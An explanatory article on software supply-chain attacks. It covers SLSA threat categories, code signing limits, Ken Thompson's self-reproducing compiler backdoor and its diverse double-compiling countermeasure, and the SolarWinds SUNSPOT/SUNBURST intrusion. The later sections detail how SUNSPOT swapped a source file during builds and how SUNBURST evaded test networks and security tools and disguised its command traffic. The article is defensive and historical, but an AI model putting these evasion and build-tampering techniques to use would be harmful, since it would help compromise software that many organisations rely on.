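# Supply-chain attacks through trusted components: the compiler backdoor, SolarWinds, xz utils and AI pipelines

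## What is a supply-chain attack, and why do defenders trust some components?

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something the target gets from others, such as a software update, a code library or a programming tool, instead of attacking the target's own defences. The target then installs the corrupted component itself. The component often contains a backdoor, which is hidden functionality that gives its author access or control (called a "trap door" in texts from the 1970s). Most known cases involve ordinary programs, but AI models are also built from tools, files and data, many of which their developers get from elsewhere.

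### From source code to installed program

A hypothetical small company publishes a photo viewer for desktop computers. Its developers write source code, the human-readable text of the program, and keep it in a repository, a shared store that records every change. Everyone downstream relies on these developers and on whoever runs the repository's server. As a check, a second developer usually reads each change before it is added.

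Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a set of industry-agreed guidelines that sorts known attacks by the stage at which they entered the supply chain. At the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap, a contractor with access to the repository added a change that redirected funds to the contractor. A second person reviewing the change could have caught it. Review would have helped less at PHP, the programming language project, where attackers took over the server that held the repository and inserted two malicious changes there.

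The viewer's developers use an existing library to decode image files. That library becomes a dependency, meaning software that another program needs in order to be built or run. Its maintainer, a person with authority to accept changes and publish releases, may well be a volunteer the company has never met. The maintainer packages the source files for each version into a release archive, which can differ from the public repository. The company's tools typically check that the archive came from the expected place and arrived intact, but few teams read its contents. In the event-stream case, as SLSA describes it, an attacker who controlled a harmless-looking dependency published a malicious version with no matching change in the source code. The image library also has its own dependencies, which have dependencies of their own, and the company relies on all of their maintainers.

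Next a compiler translates the source code into instructions that a processor can run. The developers rely on the people who wrote the compiler and on whoever supplied their copy of it. Their tests check whether the viewer works, so they would detect a compiler that produced broken programs but not one that added extra code to a working viewer.

All this happens on a build system, the machines and scripts that turn source code into the program users install. The company relies on the administrators of those machines and on every other program on them. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, the part of the guidelines that lists the attacks, describes a machine that runs several builds in a row. An attacker's build replaces `make`, the tool that runs the build steps, with a malicious version, and the next, innocent build uses it. Starting each build from a clean copy of the machine prevents this.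 People outside the company can check a file's provenance, a verifiable record of which source, tools and steps produced it. A user's software can compare that record with what it expects and reject a viewer that came from the wrong repository or build system, provided the company publishes the record and somebody checks it.

The finished file then goes for code signing, which attaches a cryptographic signature. *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper from the US standards institute NIST and the National Security Agency, divides the work among three roles. The developer submits the file, the signer guards the secret key, and the verifier is usually software on the user's machine. The signer checks that the person submitting the file is authorized to do so. The signer may also check the code itself, which the white paper recommends.

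From there the viewer reaches the user through a website, an app store or a chain of mirrors (servers that hold copies). Attackers also target this step. At Codecov, which makes software testing tools, an attacker used leaked credentials to put a malicious file in the online storage that users downloaded from directly.

In the final step, installation, the user's computer verifies the signature and runs the program, and from then on it may fetch updates without asking. This update route is a trusted channel, which means that code enters the system through it without anyone checking it again. The user now relies on everybody in the chain, though they may never have heard of the image library or the build system. Scanning the source code for flaws at the start is not enough, because someone could change the code at any later link. The user would still not know whether, in SLSA's words, "the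 code that you run is actually the code that you scanned".

### What a valid signature shows

Suppose the company releases version 3.2 of the viewer. The signing software computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file does, and signs that fingerprint with the company's private key. The user's computer recomputes the fingerprint from the file it received and checks the signature with the matching public key. A certification authority confirms the company's identity, then issues a certificate that ties the public key to the company.

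If someone swaps the file on a download server, the signature check fails, so the user doesn't have to trust the server. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) made the general point in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* that a computer can fetch a signed message from an untrusted place and still be sure who signed it.

Suppose an intruder gets into the build system the night before the release and adds a few lines that copy the user's photos to a remote server. An authorised developer submits the resulting file properly, so the signer signs it. The signed fingerprint is that of the tampered file, so the check succeeds on every user's machine. The cryptography works as intended, and the signature correctly shows who released the file and that it has not changed since. However, it does not show whether the file matches the source code in the repository.

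A certification authority confirms a developer's identity but not the developer's honesty. Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues point out that, for ordinary applications, the maker of the operating system does not vet the program, and the user may have to decide whether to trust the developer. App stores generally do some vetting before they sign. A certification authority can at most refuse certificates to developers already known to have signed malicious code, which does not prevent a first offence.

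A signature shows only that someone who controlled the key signed the file, which doesn't prove who released it, because a thief who steals the key can sign anything. A signature also doesn't show that the file is current. Version 3.1, with a security hole that the company has since repaired, still has a valid signature. The white paper therefore recommends signing the version number along with the code, so that an updater can refuse to replace a newer version with an older one.

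*Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a short companion bulletin, restates the white paper's advice and begins with secure development, before anything about keys. This order makes sense because a signature preserves whatever the earlier steps produced.

### Trusted and trustworthy

In computer security, a trusted component is one whose failure would break the system's security, whether or not it deserves that reliance. Calling a component trusted is therefore closer to a warning than to the compliment it would be in everyday speech. A component that deserves the reliance is called trustworthy. A cashier who steals from the till was trusted, because the shop's money depended on her, but she was not trustworthy.

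The US Department of Defense (1985) used "trusted" in this sense in the title of its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which defined a "trusted computing base" as all the protection mechanisms in a computer, including hardware and software, that together enforce its security policy. Lampson and colleagues define it more practically as a small amount of hardware and software that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. They then qualify this slightly, because a part outside the base can still make the system refuse something it should have allowed, though it can't make the system allow something it should have refused.

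With signatures in place, a corrupt download server can stop users of the photo viewer from getting version 3.2, but it cannot make their computers accept a false copy, so the server is outside the trusted computing base. The base still includes the build system, the compiler, the image library, the signing key and the developers. It is no longer small, and most of it was added because somebody needed a library or a tool, without anyone deciding that it deserved to be relied on. Attackers have good reason to prefer these parts, since the other defences accept what they produce.

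### Why checking has to stop somewhere

A threat model is a defender's statement of what they are protecting, from whom, against which routes of attack, and what they assume is safe. For the viewer, it might be to protect users' computers from strangers on the network who replace the download, and to assume that the developers, the compiler and the build system are safe. Many organisations never write down a threat model, but their decisions about what to check and what to leave unchecked imply one.

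The last part of the definition is what defenders assume is safe. Some of these assumptions may come from laziness, but no defender can avoid them all. If the company decides to check its compiler, an engineer might open the finished viewer in a disassembler, a program that turns machine instructions back into a readable form, and compare the result with the source code. She now relies on the disassembler, which somebody also compiled, possibly with the same compiler. The disassembler runs on an operating system, and a corrupted operating system could give it different bytes from the ones that will later run. She can inspect the operating system with further tools, but she still relies on the processor.

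*Threats & mitigations* gives an example of this problem with `tar`, a common program for packing files into archives. An attacker alters `tar` so that it inserts a backdoor into every program it packs, and a company that uses it to package its product ships the backdoor. The document proposes applying SLSA to the build tools too, by checking each one against its provenance before the build starts. This would catch a copy of `tar` that someone altered after its makers built it. If the attack came earlier, the defender has to look at how the makers built `tar`, and with which tools. SLSA describes the check as only a partial mitigation.

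So the guidelines accept that "trusted computing bases are unavoidable" and focus on where best to put them. They recommend relying on a few shared platforms, having specialists examine those carefully by hand, and using software to verify the many files those platforms produce. It is hard to see how else the work could scale, since a large organisation may use thousands of packages. But a shared platform becomes a much better target, because one successful intrusion reaches every project that builds on it.

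Lampson and colleagues are unusually open about where their analysis stops. They assume that the encrypted channels, and the hardware and local operating system on each machine, are trusted, and they analyse the security of everything else in their system. They make the modest claim that stating assumptions precisely lets people see what follows from them, decide whether they like the consequences, and work out later what went wrong if they did not.

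The point where defenders stop checking and start trusting also moves. Version 1.0 of SLSA covered only the build. SLSA (2025), a candidate text for version 1.2, added requirements for how producers manage their source code. *Threats & mitigations* still lists attacks that the guidelines do not address, including two trusted colleagues conspiring to approve a bad change, a change written to look innocent to its reviewer, and a reviewer approving a change without reading it. These dangers are known, but the scheme cannot check for them, so a defender who adopts SLSA still has to decide what to do about them.

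### Three points of entry

The compiler backdoor, SolarWinds and xz utils attacks each enter the path from source to user at a different place. In all three, the harmful code is in the file before anyone would sign it, so a signature check does not detect it.

The first is the tool that builds the software. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that put a backdoor that appeared in no source code into the programs it compiled.

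In an attack disclosed in 2020, intruders planted a program on the build system of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. The program inserted a backdoor into the company's updates.

The attack on xz utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, came through the person who publishes the software. A volunteer who had become a maintainer released versions containing a backdoor in 2024. Technical guidelines offer the least help with this entry point. *Threats & mitigations* says that its controls cannot directly stop a producer who means harm. Users must find some other basis for trusting the people whose software they install, such as an active community of users or a reputation to lose, which the paper calls "a judgement call with no straightforward answer".

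## How can a compiler hide a backdoor that its source code does not show?

In his Turing Award lecture of October 1983, printed as *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) explained how he had altered the C compiler for the Unix operating system at Bell Labs. The altered compiler added a backdoor to `login`, the program that checks users' passwords. Nobody could find the backdoor by reading the source code of `login` or even of the compiler. Thompson had taken the idea from an Air Force critique of Multics, an older operating system.

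The C compiler is itself written in C. Programmers make a new version by editing its source code and running the existing compiler on it, which produces a new binary, a file of machine instructions. What the new binary does therefore depends on both the source code, which people read, and the old binary, which almost nobody reads.

### Thompson's three steps

Thompson began with an old student puzzle: write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. The solution is to store the text once and use it twice, because a program can't hold its whole text in quotation marks. That text would have to include the quotation, and so on without end. NYU's *Class 25* (2022), a set of computer science course notes, gives a version in English, `Print this followed by its quotation: "Print this followed by its quotation"`. Anyone who follows the instruction writes that same line. The words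 appear once as an instruction and once as the text it works on. Thompson pointed out that such a program can carry any amount of extra text and will copy that too.

A compiler's binary can retain a fact after it has been removed from the source. C programmers write `\n` inside text to mean a line break, which the computer stores as character number 10. The compiler's source handles this translation with a line that amounts to "if you find a backslash and an n, produce `'\n'`". The number 10 appears nowhere in the source, but the line works because the existing binary, which compiles it, already translates `'\n'` as 10 and so writes a 10 into the new binary.

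Somebody had to break the circle once. In the retelling by Russ Cox, a programmer who worked on the Go language, the first version of the line has to say 10 outright. The programmer compiles that version, installs the result, changes the line to `'\n'` and compiles again. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, says the compiler has now "learned" the value. Every later compiler inherits the 10 from the binary that built it. (Thompson's own example was a rarer character, the vertical tab, number 11.)

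Thompson then hid a backdoor in the compiler the same way as the 10. He added a test to the compiler that looked for the source code of `login`. On a match, the compiler produced a `login` that accepted a password of Thompson's choosing as well as the user's real one. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this test, so he added a second one that looked for the source code of the compiler itself. When that test matched, the compiler inserted both tests into its output. He needed the self-reproducing program for this step because the inserted code has to include its own text.

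Thompson compiled this modified source once, installed the binary as the official compiler, and restored the clean source. From then on, whenever someone compiled the clean source, the installed binary put both tests into the new compiler.

### The code from 1975

At a conference in March 2023, Thompson said he had been waiting since the lecture for someone to ask him for the code. Cox saw the video in September, asked for the code, and received it by email. It consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. The archive gives a modification date of 19 June 1975, and the code does not work on the Unix release of June 1974, so Thompson wrote it between those dates.

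Cox ran the backdoored compiler on an emulator of the Unix version it was made for. A function named `codenih` ("nih" is for "not invented here") examines each line of source before the rest of the compiler gets it. If the line is the one in `login` that encrypts the typed password, the function appends a few instructions that let in anyone who types "codenih" as the password.

To find the compiler's own source, the function looks for an unusual line, then for the loop that reads input, then for the line that writes out the last of the output. A counter tracks its progress through these three steps. Many programs contain an input loop like the compiler's, and without the counter the function might have altered one of them and exposed the backdoor. If it finds all three, a companion function adds the full text of the backdoor to the end of the file. The text comes from a long array of numbers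 that encodes the backdoor's own source, which is the self-reproducing program of the first step. The 20-line script turns the source into those numbers. Thompson also made the function do nothing when a programmer asks to see the compiler's intermediate output, where the extra lines would have been visible.

Cox compiled the clean source with the clean compiler and got a file of 10,724 bytes. The backdoored compiler was 12,918 bytes, and when he used it to compile the same clean source, the result was also 12,918 bytes. The two backdoored files differed in a few places only because each included the name of its source file, and after one more round of compiling they were identical. He installed the result, rebuilt the compiler and `login` from clean source, and logged in as root, the account with full control of the machine, using the password "codenih".

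The backdoor works by substituting text in lines of source code as the compiler reads them. Cox was surprised by how little code this took, because he had always imagined elaborate pattern matching deep inside the compiler. He then wrote a version for the present-day Go compiler that makes a program print "backdoored!" instead of "hello, world". That version also survived a rebuild of the compiler from clean source.

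### The release to PWB

Thompson did try the compiler on a neighbouring group at Bell Labs, PWB (Programmer's Workbench). He arranged for them to take a copy, then watched to see whether they would find anything. The many accounts differ on small points, but after comparing them, Cox thinks it clear that PWB copied the compiler, that the `login` program on their system later acquired the backdoor, and that they realised something was wrong because the compiler grew each time it compiled itself.

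The growth came from a bug that added one zero byte to a string in each generation. According to an earlier account by Cox, which NYU quotes, someone investigating the growth compiled the compiler through an assembly listing, a readable form of the machine instructions. The backdoor did not run in that mode, so the new compiler did not contain it.

PWB noticed a symptom of the backdoor and removed the cause, apparently by luck. Thompson said in 2023 that PWB broke the backdoor without finding out what it was. Earlier accounts that the attack was never noticed therefore look too strong. *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (Schneier, 2006), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, says that the victim never noticed, even after disassembling the binaries. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009), a doctoral dissertation, says that nobody ever detected the attack,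 and adds that Thompson had also altered the disassembler to hide the backdoor. The code that Cox ran contains nothing aimed at a disassembler, but Thompson did not keep the buggy version that PWB had, so the claim about the disassembler remains unconfirmed.

PWB was lucky that a bug in Thompson's code made the compiler grow. That gives defenders little reassurance, because the surviving version doesn't have the bug and doesn't grow.

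The *Jargon File*, a dictionary of programmers' slang, repeats a rumour that the backdoored `login` reached another company and let someone in under the name "kt". Cox rejects the rumour because the backdoor accepts a special password for an existing account and does not create new accounts.

### Infected tools outside Bell Labs

Attackers have since infected programming tools in real attacks. In 2009 analysts discovered Induc, a virus that attacked installations of Delphi, a commercial programming system. According to Wheeler, an infected installation infected every program it compiled. This resembles Thompson's attack, but the NYU notes overstate the similarity by calling it "the same attack". Induc altered a standard library that Delphi builds into every program and left the compiler itself unchanged. It spread because an infected program, when run, searched that computer for another copy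 of Delphi. A developer could remove it by reinstalling Delphi from the maker's copy. Because Induc went into every program, antivirus companies had plenty of samples, whereas Thompson's compiler altered only two programs.

In the XcodeGhost attack of 2015, someone put altered copies of Xcode, Apple's toolkit for writing iPhone apps, on Chinese file-sharing services. Developers downloaded them because Apple's servers were slow. The apps they built contained extra code that sent information about the phone to the attacker, and some of these apps reached Apple's App Store, including a version of the messaging service WeChat. The altered toolkit could not reproduce itself, so a developer who downloaded the next version from Apple was free of it. Checking Apple's signature on the toolkit would have exposed the altered copy immediately.

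Both attacks corrupted a tool that developers relied on, and the malicious code did not appear in the source code of the finished programs. But neither had Thompson's central feature, a compiler that reinserts the backdoor when someone rebuilds the compiler from clean source. Attackers may not have needed it. Cox says there are far easier ways to attack a supply chain, since most people run binaries that nobody has compared with any source code.

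### Checking one compiler against another

For about twenty years the usual view, which Schneier described as something "everyone knows", was that Thompson's attack had no defence. The obvious remedies do fail. Rebuilding the compiler from clean source doesn't remove the backdoor, as Cox's run showed. Compiling the source with a different compiler and comparing the two binaries doesn't reveal it either, because two compilers will translate the same program into different machine instructions even when neither has a backdoor.

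In 1998 the programmer Henry Spencer suggested a way around this in a message to a mailing list. Wheeler (2010) named the method, stated its assumptions and tested it in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a conference paper that first appeared in 2005.

Let *A* be the binary of the suspect compiler and *s* the source code that it supposedly came from. Let *T* be the binary of an independent compiler for the same language. Write c(*s*, *X*) for the file one gets by compiling *s* with compiler *X*. In the simplest case, where *A* is supposed to have compiled itself, diverse double-compiling goes as follows:

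1. Compile *s* with the suspect compiler and check that c(*s*, *A*) = *A*.
2. Compile *s* with the independent compiler, which gives *B* = c(*s*, *T*).
3. Compile *s* again, this time with *B*, which gives *C* = c(*s*, *B*).
4. Compare *C* with *A*, bit for bit.

If *A* is honest, then *A* and *B* are two translations of the same source code. Their instructions differ because different compilers produced them, but they should do the same thing. When they compile *s*, they should produce the same output, so c(*s*, *B*) = c(*s*, *A*) = *A*, and the comparison succeeds.

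Suppose *A* contains Thompson's backdoor. Step 1 still succeeds because the backdoored compiler reproduces itself, but that step only checks that the tester can repeat the build. The tester makes *B* and *C* without using *A*, so anything that exists only in *A*'s binary can't get into *C*, and the comparison fails. On Cox's emulated machine, *A* would have been 12,918 bytes and *C* 10,724.

The independent compiler can be slow and can even produce code for a different processor. As Cox notes, the tester doesn't need to know in advance which of the two compilers is bad. If the files match, either both compilers are clean or both contain the same backdoor.

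The 2009 dissertation extends the method to compilers built by a different compiler, often an older version of the same one. If *p* is the source of this parent compiler, the tester computes c(*s*, c(*p*, *T*)) and compares the result with *A*. The dissertation also contains a formal proof, which Wheeler checked by computer, that under the stated assumptions a match means the binary does what its source code specifies.

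### What the test assumes

One assumption is that the compiler is deterministic, meaning that the same source and settings always give the same output. A compiler that writes the time of day into its files will fail the comparison even if it has no backdoor. The tester also has to reproduce every setting that affects the output, and the two compilers must interpret the parts of the language that *s* uses in the same way.

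The test shows only that *A* corresponds to *s*, not that *s* is free of backdoors. If someone has written a backdoor into *s* in plain view, *A* and *C* will both contain it and will match perfectly. Somebody still has to read the source, but once the test has passed, reading it tells them something about the binary.

The most important assumption is about *T*, which Wheeler calls the "trusted" compiler. He means that the tester has justified confidence in it, which is closer to what computer security calls trustworthy. *T* can contain backdoors, as long as none would affect this compilation in the same way as the backdoor in *A*. The machine that runs the test and the program that compares the files must meet the same condition.

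An attacker must therefore corrupt *T* as well, with exactly matching effects, to beat the test, and usually can't know which compiler the defender will choose. The defender can choose one after the attack, repeat the test with several compilers, or write a new one and keep it secret. Wheeler observes that attackers usually have the advantage in computer security because they need only one weak point, but that the defender has the advantage here.

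### Four test compilers

In the 2005 paper, Wheeler first tested the Tiny C Compiler, or tcc, with the widely used compiler GCC as *T*. The files did not match, and it took him considerable work to trace the differences to two faults in tcc. One made tcc use longer forms of some instructions than necessary. The other left two bytes of junk next to certain numbers, because tcc stored a 10-byte value in a 12-byte space without filling the rest. After he worked around both faults, the files matched exactly.

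So the method can detect two stray bytes. But the test is weak evidence that tcc was clean, because Wheeler had also used GCC to build the first tcc in the series, so the two compilers were not independent. He presented the test as a demonstration, and the lack of independence doesn't matter for that purpose.

The dissertation added three more tests. Two used small Lisp compilers written by the researcher Wolfgang Goerigk. One compiler was correct, and the other had a deliberate self-reproducing backdoor, the only real attack in the four tests. Both could compile themselves, and they gave the same output for a program that computes factorials but different outputs for a program called `login`. Diverse double-compiling reproduced the correct compiler exactly and failed to reproduce the corrupted one. A listing of the differences showed code that looked for `login`, which a correct compiler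 has no reason to do.

The last compiler Wheeler tested was GCC itself, version 3.0.4, with a commercial compiler from Intel as *T*. He had wanted to check the copy of GCC that came with Fedora, a popular version of Linux, but Fedora's makers had not kept enough information to rebuild it exactly, so he had to build his own. He ruled out several newer versions because Intel's compiler could not easily compile them. The files differed at first because GCC's build scripts failed to recompile one library, so the finished compiler contained code produced by two different compilers. Once this was fixed, the files matched exactly.

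This shows that the method works on a large compiler in professional use, though applying it took a lot of work. None of Wheeler's four tests checked a binary that other people were already running. He tried to check one only once, and couldn't because records were missing.

### Small seeds and long chains

One way for a defender to get a trustworthy compiler *T* is to write one small enough for somebody to read in full. *T* has to compile only one program, so it can be slow and can leave out every feature that program doesn't use.

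Bootstrapping takes this further by starting from a seed, a binary short enough for a person to check instruction by instruction. The builder uses the seed to build a simple assembler, uses the assembler to build a simple compiler, and continues through larger compilers until one can compile the compiler she wants. Everything after the seed is built from source code that people can read. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* discusses GNU Mes, one such project, as a real-world application of Wheeler's method.

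His dissertation warns that if everyone always builds from one trusted starting point and never compares the result with anything, the attacker's target just moves to that starting point and the process that uses it. A readable seed makes this less worrying, but the builder still benefits from building by a second route and comparing the results.

The Go project's developers never required the Go compiler to compile itself. They build each version with an earlier release, in a chain that goes back to Go 1.4, which is written in C. Anyone can use 1.4 to compile 1.5, then 1.5 to compile 1.6, and so on to the present. Cox's colleagues have published programs that automate such checks, and they used them to verify one version of the Go tools in Ubuntu, another popular version of Linux, without running Ubuntu. Cox concludes that a backdoor that exists only in a binary cannot go undetected.

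That is true only if somebody reads every release in the chain. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which an attacker adds self-reproducing code to the source of version 2 and removes it in version 3. The binary of version 2 is corrupt, and because it compiles version 3, the binary of version 3 is corrupt too, although its source is clean. A reviewer who reads only the latest source, or who compares only the oldest version with the newest, will miss the attack. Go's chain is public, so anyone can still find the evidence in the source of version 2.

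The chain also depends on whichever C compiler builds Go 1.4. A builder could run the chain twice, starting from two unrelated C compilers, and check that the later releases are identical, which amounts to diverse double-compiling.

### How much of Thompson's moral survives?

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that no amount of checking source code would protect anyone.

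For compilers, the countermeasure refutes the second claim. A reviewer who reads a compiler's source and then finds that the binary passes the test has good reason to think that the binary does what the source describes. The countermeasure also weakens the first claim, because the reviewer wrote neither *A* nor *T*. She relies on their makers having been independent of each other, which gives her the assurance that Thompson thought she could get only by writing the code herself.

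Writing your own code is a poor safeguard, because even a programmer who writes every line of an application relies on a compiler, an assembler and a processor that other people made. Thompson said he could have put his backdoor into any of these. Taken literally, his advice would require people to build their own computers. Wheeler replies that everyone has to rely on others, for food and housing as much as for software, and that the real problem with Thompson's attack was that people had no practical way to check for it.

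Checking the compiler still leaves the components beneath it, down to the processor, to be trusted. The security researcher Gadi Evron raised this objection when Wheeler announced his dissertation on a mailing list. In the thread, titled *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Evron (2009) wrote that at some point one has to take something on "blind faith". Wheeler replied that a tester can redefine "compiler" to include other components. In the dissertation's version of this, the tester counts the libraries, the operating system and the start-up software as part of *A* and rebuilds them all on a different machine. This answers the objection for software, though the process is laborious.

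It is much weaker for hardware. A computer can quickly check whether two files are identical, but two chips of the same design always differ slightly because of small manufacturing defects, so it isn't clear what "identical" should mean for chips. Manufacturers often keep the final layout secret, even from the chip's designers, and a test on one chip applies only to that chip. Evron's objection holds here, and so does Thompson's remark that a well-installed bug in microcode, the lowest layer of instructions inside a processor, would be almost impossible to detect.

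Even for software, Wheeler compares a successful test to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one. The theorem is certain, but its assumption about *T* has to be supported by evidence, and the tester can strengthen that evidence by repeating the test with other compilers.

The method also does not detect backdoors written into the source code itself. In 2003 someone tried to add one to Linux with two new lines that had a single equals sign where a reader would expect two. In C, one equals sign changes a value and two compare values, so at a glance the lines looked like an ordinary check. The project's tools flagged a discrepancy, and the developers soon worked out what the lines were for. If the lines had stayed in, even a compiler that had not been tampered with would have included the backdoor in the compiled program.

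## How did a backdoor get into SolarWinds' signed updates?

In 2020 intruders put a backdoor into signed updates for Orion, the flagship product of the Texas company SolarWinds. They used two malicious programs, which investigators named SUNSPOT and SUNBURST. SUNSPOT ran on SolarWinds' build machine and inserted SUNBURST, the backdoor that ran on customers' machines.

### Orion's place in customers' networks

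Orion monitors a network and manages the devices on it, so it needs privileged access to a customer's systems, as TechRadar's *The inside story of the infamous SolarWinds hack* points out. An intruder inside Orion would therefore start with access that usually takes a lot of work to get, on a machine that has good reason to contact many others. US federal agencies used Orion widely, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

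Orion also brought in 45% of SolarWinds' revenue in 2020, according to *Uncharted Territory*, the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary of a later lawsuit.

### From first access to disclosure

In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dated the earliest suspicious activity on the company's systems to September 2019. ITPro's *SolarWinds hackers first breached systems in September 2019* gives the day as 4 September. In August 2021, two of the company's lawyers told the Senate Intelligence Committee that investigators had since found unauthorised access as early as January 2019 (Merrigan and Phillips, 2021).

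The intruders were therefore inside for about nine months before they tampered with Orion. In that time they stole credentials and studied the company's development systems, according to SolarWinds' May 2021 post, *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*. The company also found that the intruders had read some employees' email and moved files. It believes the files contained source code but could not determine their actual contents.

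In October 2019 they made a trial run, changing an Orion release just enough to find out whether they could insert code into a build. That release did not contain SUNBURST. (Other accounts differ on the dates. ITPro puts the trial in December, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2023), summarising the same lawsuit, has SUNBURST going into Orion from November 2019.)

The copy of SUNSPOT that investigators recovered has a build date of 20 February 2020. SolarWinds describes it as an updated version of the tool, which suggests the intruders had used an earlier version for the trial. On 24 March SolarWinds signed a component containing the backdoor, and customers could download affected updates until early June. Three released versions of Orion contained SUNBURST. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also lists two release candidates (near-final versions for testing) as affected.

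In June 2020 the intruders removed their malicious code from SolarWinds' systems. The company did not notice the code being added or removed, and learned of the attack from outsiders on 12 December. The next day the security firm FireEye, itself one of the victims, disclosed the attack in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020).

### SUNSPOT, step by step

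SUNSPOT had a file name that resembled a Windows component, and it started whenever the build machine did. It kept an encrypted log in a file that looked like one from VMware, a common program for running virtual machines. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security firm that worked on the investigation, describes how it operated:

1. Every second, SUNSPOT searched the list of running programs for MSBuild, the Microsoft tool that manages the compiling of a project.
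2. When it found MSBuild, it read the command that had started it from the computer's memory. If the command did not name the Orion project, SUNSPOT did nothing.
3. If the command did name Orion, SUNSPOT computed a hash of one source file, `InventoryManager.cs`, and compared it with a stored value. It then decrypted its own altered version of the file and checked the hash of that too.
4. If both hashes were right, it saved a copy of the original file and put the altered version in its place under the same name.
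5. The compiler read the altered file along with the rest of Orion's source code and compiled it as usual.
6. When MSBuild finished, SUNSPOT put the original file back and deleted the spare copy.

It had to check so often because the swap only works before the compiler has read the file.

The hash checks protected the intruders from being noticed. If a SolarWinds programmer had edited `InventoryManager.cs`, the intruders' altered version, which was based on the older text, might no longer have fit the rest of Orion. The build might then have failed, and developers investigate failed builds. With the check in place, SUNSPOT would leave the edited file alone, and that build would not contain the backdoor. The check also means that the intruders must have had an exact copy of the file beforehand. CrowdStrike concluded that they understood how SolarWinds built Orion before they wrote the tool.

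Compilers can also print warnings about questionable code even when a build succeeds. The altered file therefore contained instructions that turned warnings off just before the intruders' lines and back on afterwards. A few of those lines sat inside a legitimate Orion function and started the backdoor in the background. If it failed to start, they discarded the error.

The intruders could also switch SUNSPOT off safely. Killing the program in the middle of a swap could have left Orion's source half changed and broken the build, so SUNSPOT checked for a signal that its operators could set. When it detected the signal, it finished any swap in progress before exiting.

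### Why a code review and a signature check would both have passed

The altered version of `InventoryManager.cs` was in its folder on SolarWinds' build machine only while MSBuild was running. The intruders never changed the source code repository, so a reviewer who read the file there would have found it clean. An engineer who opened it on the build machine a minute after the build would also have seen the clean version.

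As with the tampered photo viewer, the backdoor was already in the file when SolarWinds signed it, so a signature check would have passed. The intruders did not need to steal the key. Ramakrishna (2021), the company's new chief executive, told the Senate in *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* that code signing practices had "proven to be inadequate".

Like Thompson's compiler, SUNSPOT replaced source text at the moment of compiling. But the compiler at SolarWinds had not been tampered with and was only given the wrong file. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling tests whether a compiler matches its own source, so it would not have detected this attack. SUNSPOT was also easier to remove than Thompson's backdoor because it could not reproduce itself. Once it was gone from the build machine, the next build from the same repository was clean.

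Formal certification would probably have missed the backdoor too. Senators asked whether testing under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security, would have found it. Merrigan and Phillips answered that SolarWinds did not think so, because the level that applied to Orion does not involve deep penetration testing. SolarWinds also had not submitted the affected versions. An evaluation can take up to a year, so the company submitted only some versions, and customers who relied on the certificate were running updates that no evaluator had seen.

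FireEye found the backdoor in the finished file, in readable form and under a name chosen to look like part of Orion. Someone would have had to compare the compiled program with the source code to notice it, and SolarWinds introduced such a check only after the attack.

### What SUNBURST did after installation

On a customer's system, Orion loaded SUNBURST as part of an ordinary plug-in. SUNBURST then began a long series of checks that could make it stop (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020, *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details*).

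SUNBURST first checked that it was running inside the right Orion program, then checked the age of its own file. If the file was newer than a randomly chosen limit of 12 to 14 days, SUNBURST stopped, and one of Orion's regular background tasks started it again later. A customer who installed the update on a test machine and watched it for a week would have seen nothing unusual.

The backdoor then checked the machine's network. It stopped if the machine did not belong to a centrally managed Windows network, which most organisations have and home computers usually lack. It also stopped if the network's name contained an entry from a short list that included "test", "solarwinds" and "lab.local". Eckels and colleagues suspect these were SolarWinds' internal networks. If they are right, the backdoor stayed inactive on the machines where the company's own staff were most likely to try out a new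 version.

Next, SUNBURST looked for security and analysis tools. Its code contained only hashes of their names, so an analyst could not easily tell which tools it was looking for. If it found certain programs or drivers running, it waited and tried again later. For some security services, it changed a Windows setting so that they would not start after the next reboot. Eckels and colleagues think these checks helped SUNBURST escape detection for seven months.

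SUNBURST contacted the intruders only after all this, at first through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to turn names into numerical addresses. It generated a name under a domain that the intruders controlled and looked up that name's address. The generated part contained the customer's network name in encoded form, so the intruders could tell from the lookup which organisation they had reached. SUNBURST made these lookups at random intervals of up to nine hours.

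The reply was an ordinary-looking address, which SUNBURST compared with a built-in list of ranges instead of connecting to it. Each range stood for a command, such as to keep waiting, become active or shut down for good. To activate a backdoor, the intruders also sent the name of a second server, which SUNBURST ignored unless the address just before it was in one of three particular ranges.

From then on, SUNBURST exchanged web traffic with the second server. It disguised its messages as those of the Orion Improvement Program, a genuine SolarWinds initiative, and labelled them as Orion events. Some entries in each message were random filler. The server's replies looked like harmless technical data containing long identification codes. SUNBURST joined these codes together and decoded them into a command. The commands let the intruders list, create and delete files, start programs, change Windows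 settings and reboot the machine.

This two-stage arrangement let the intruders choose their victims. Every working copy sent back a name showing where it was, so they could activate the few copies that interested them and leave the rest waiting or turn them off. Defenders later found the shutdown order and, according to Ramakrishna, used it to make the backdoor inert. Eckels and colleagues warn, however, that a disabled copy does not prove an organisation was safe, because the intruders might have got further into its network before that.

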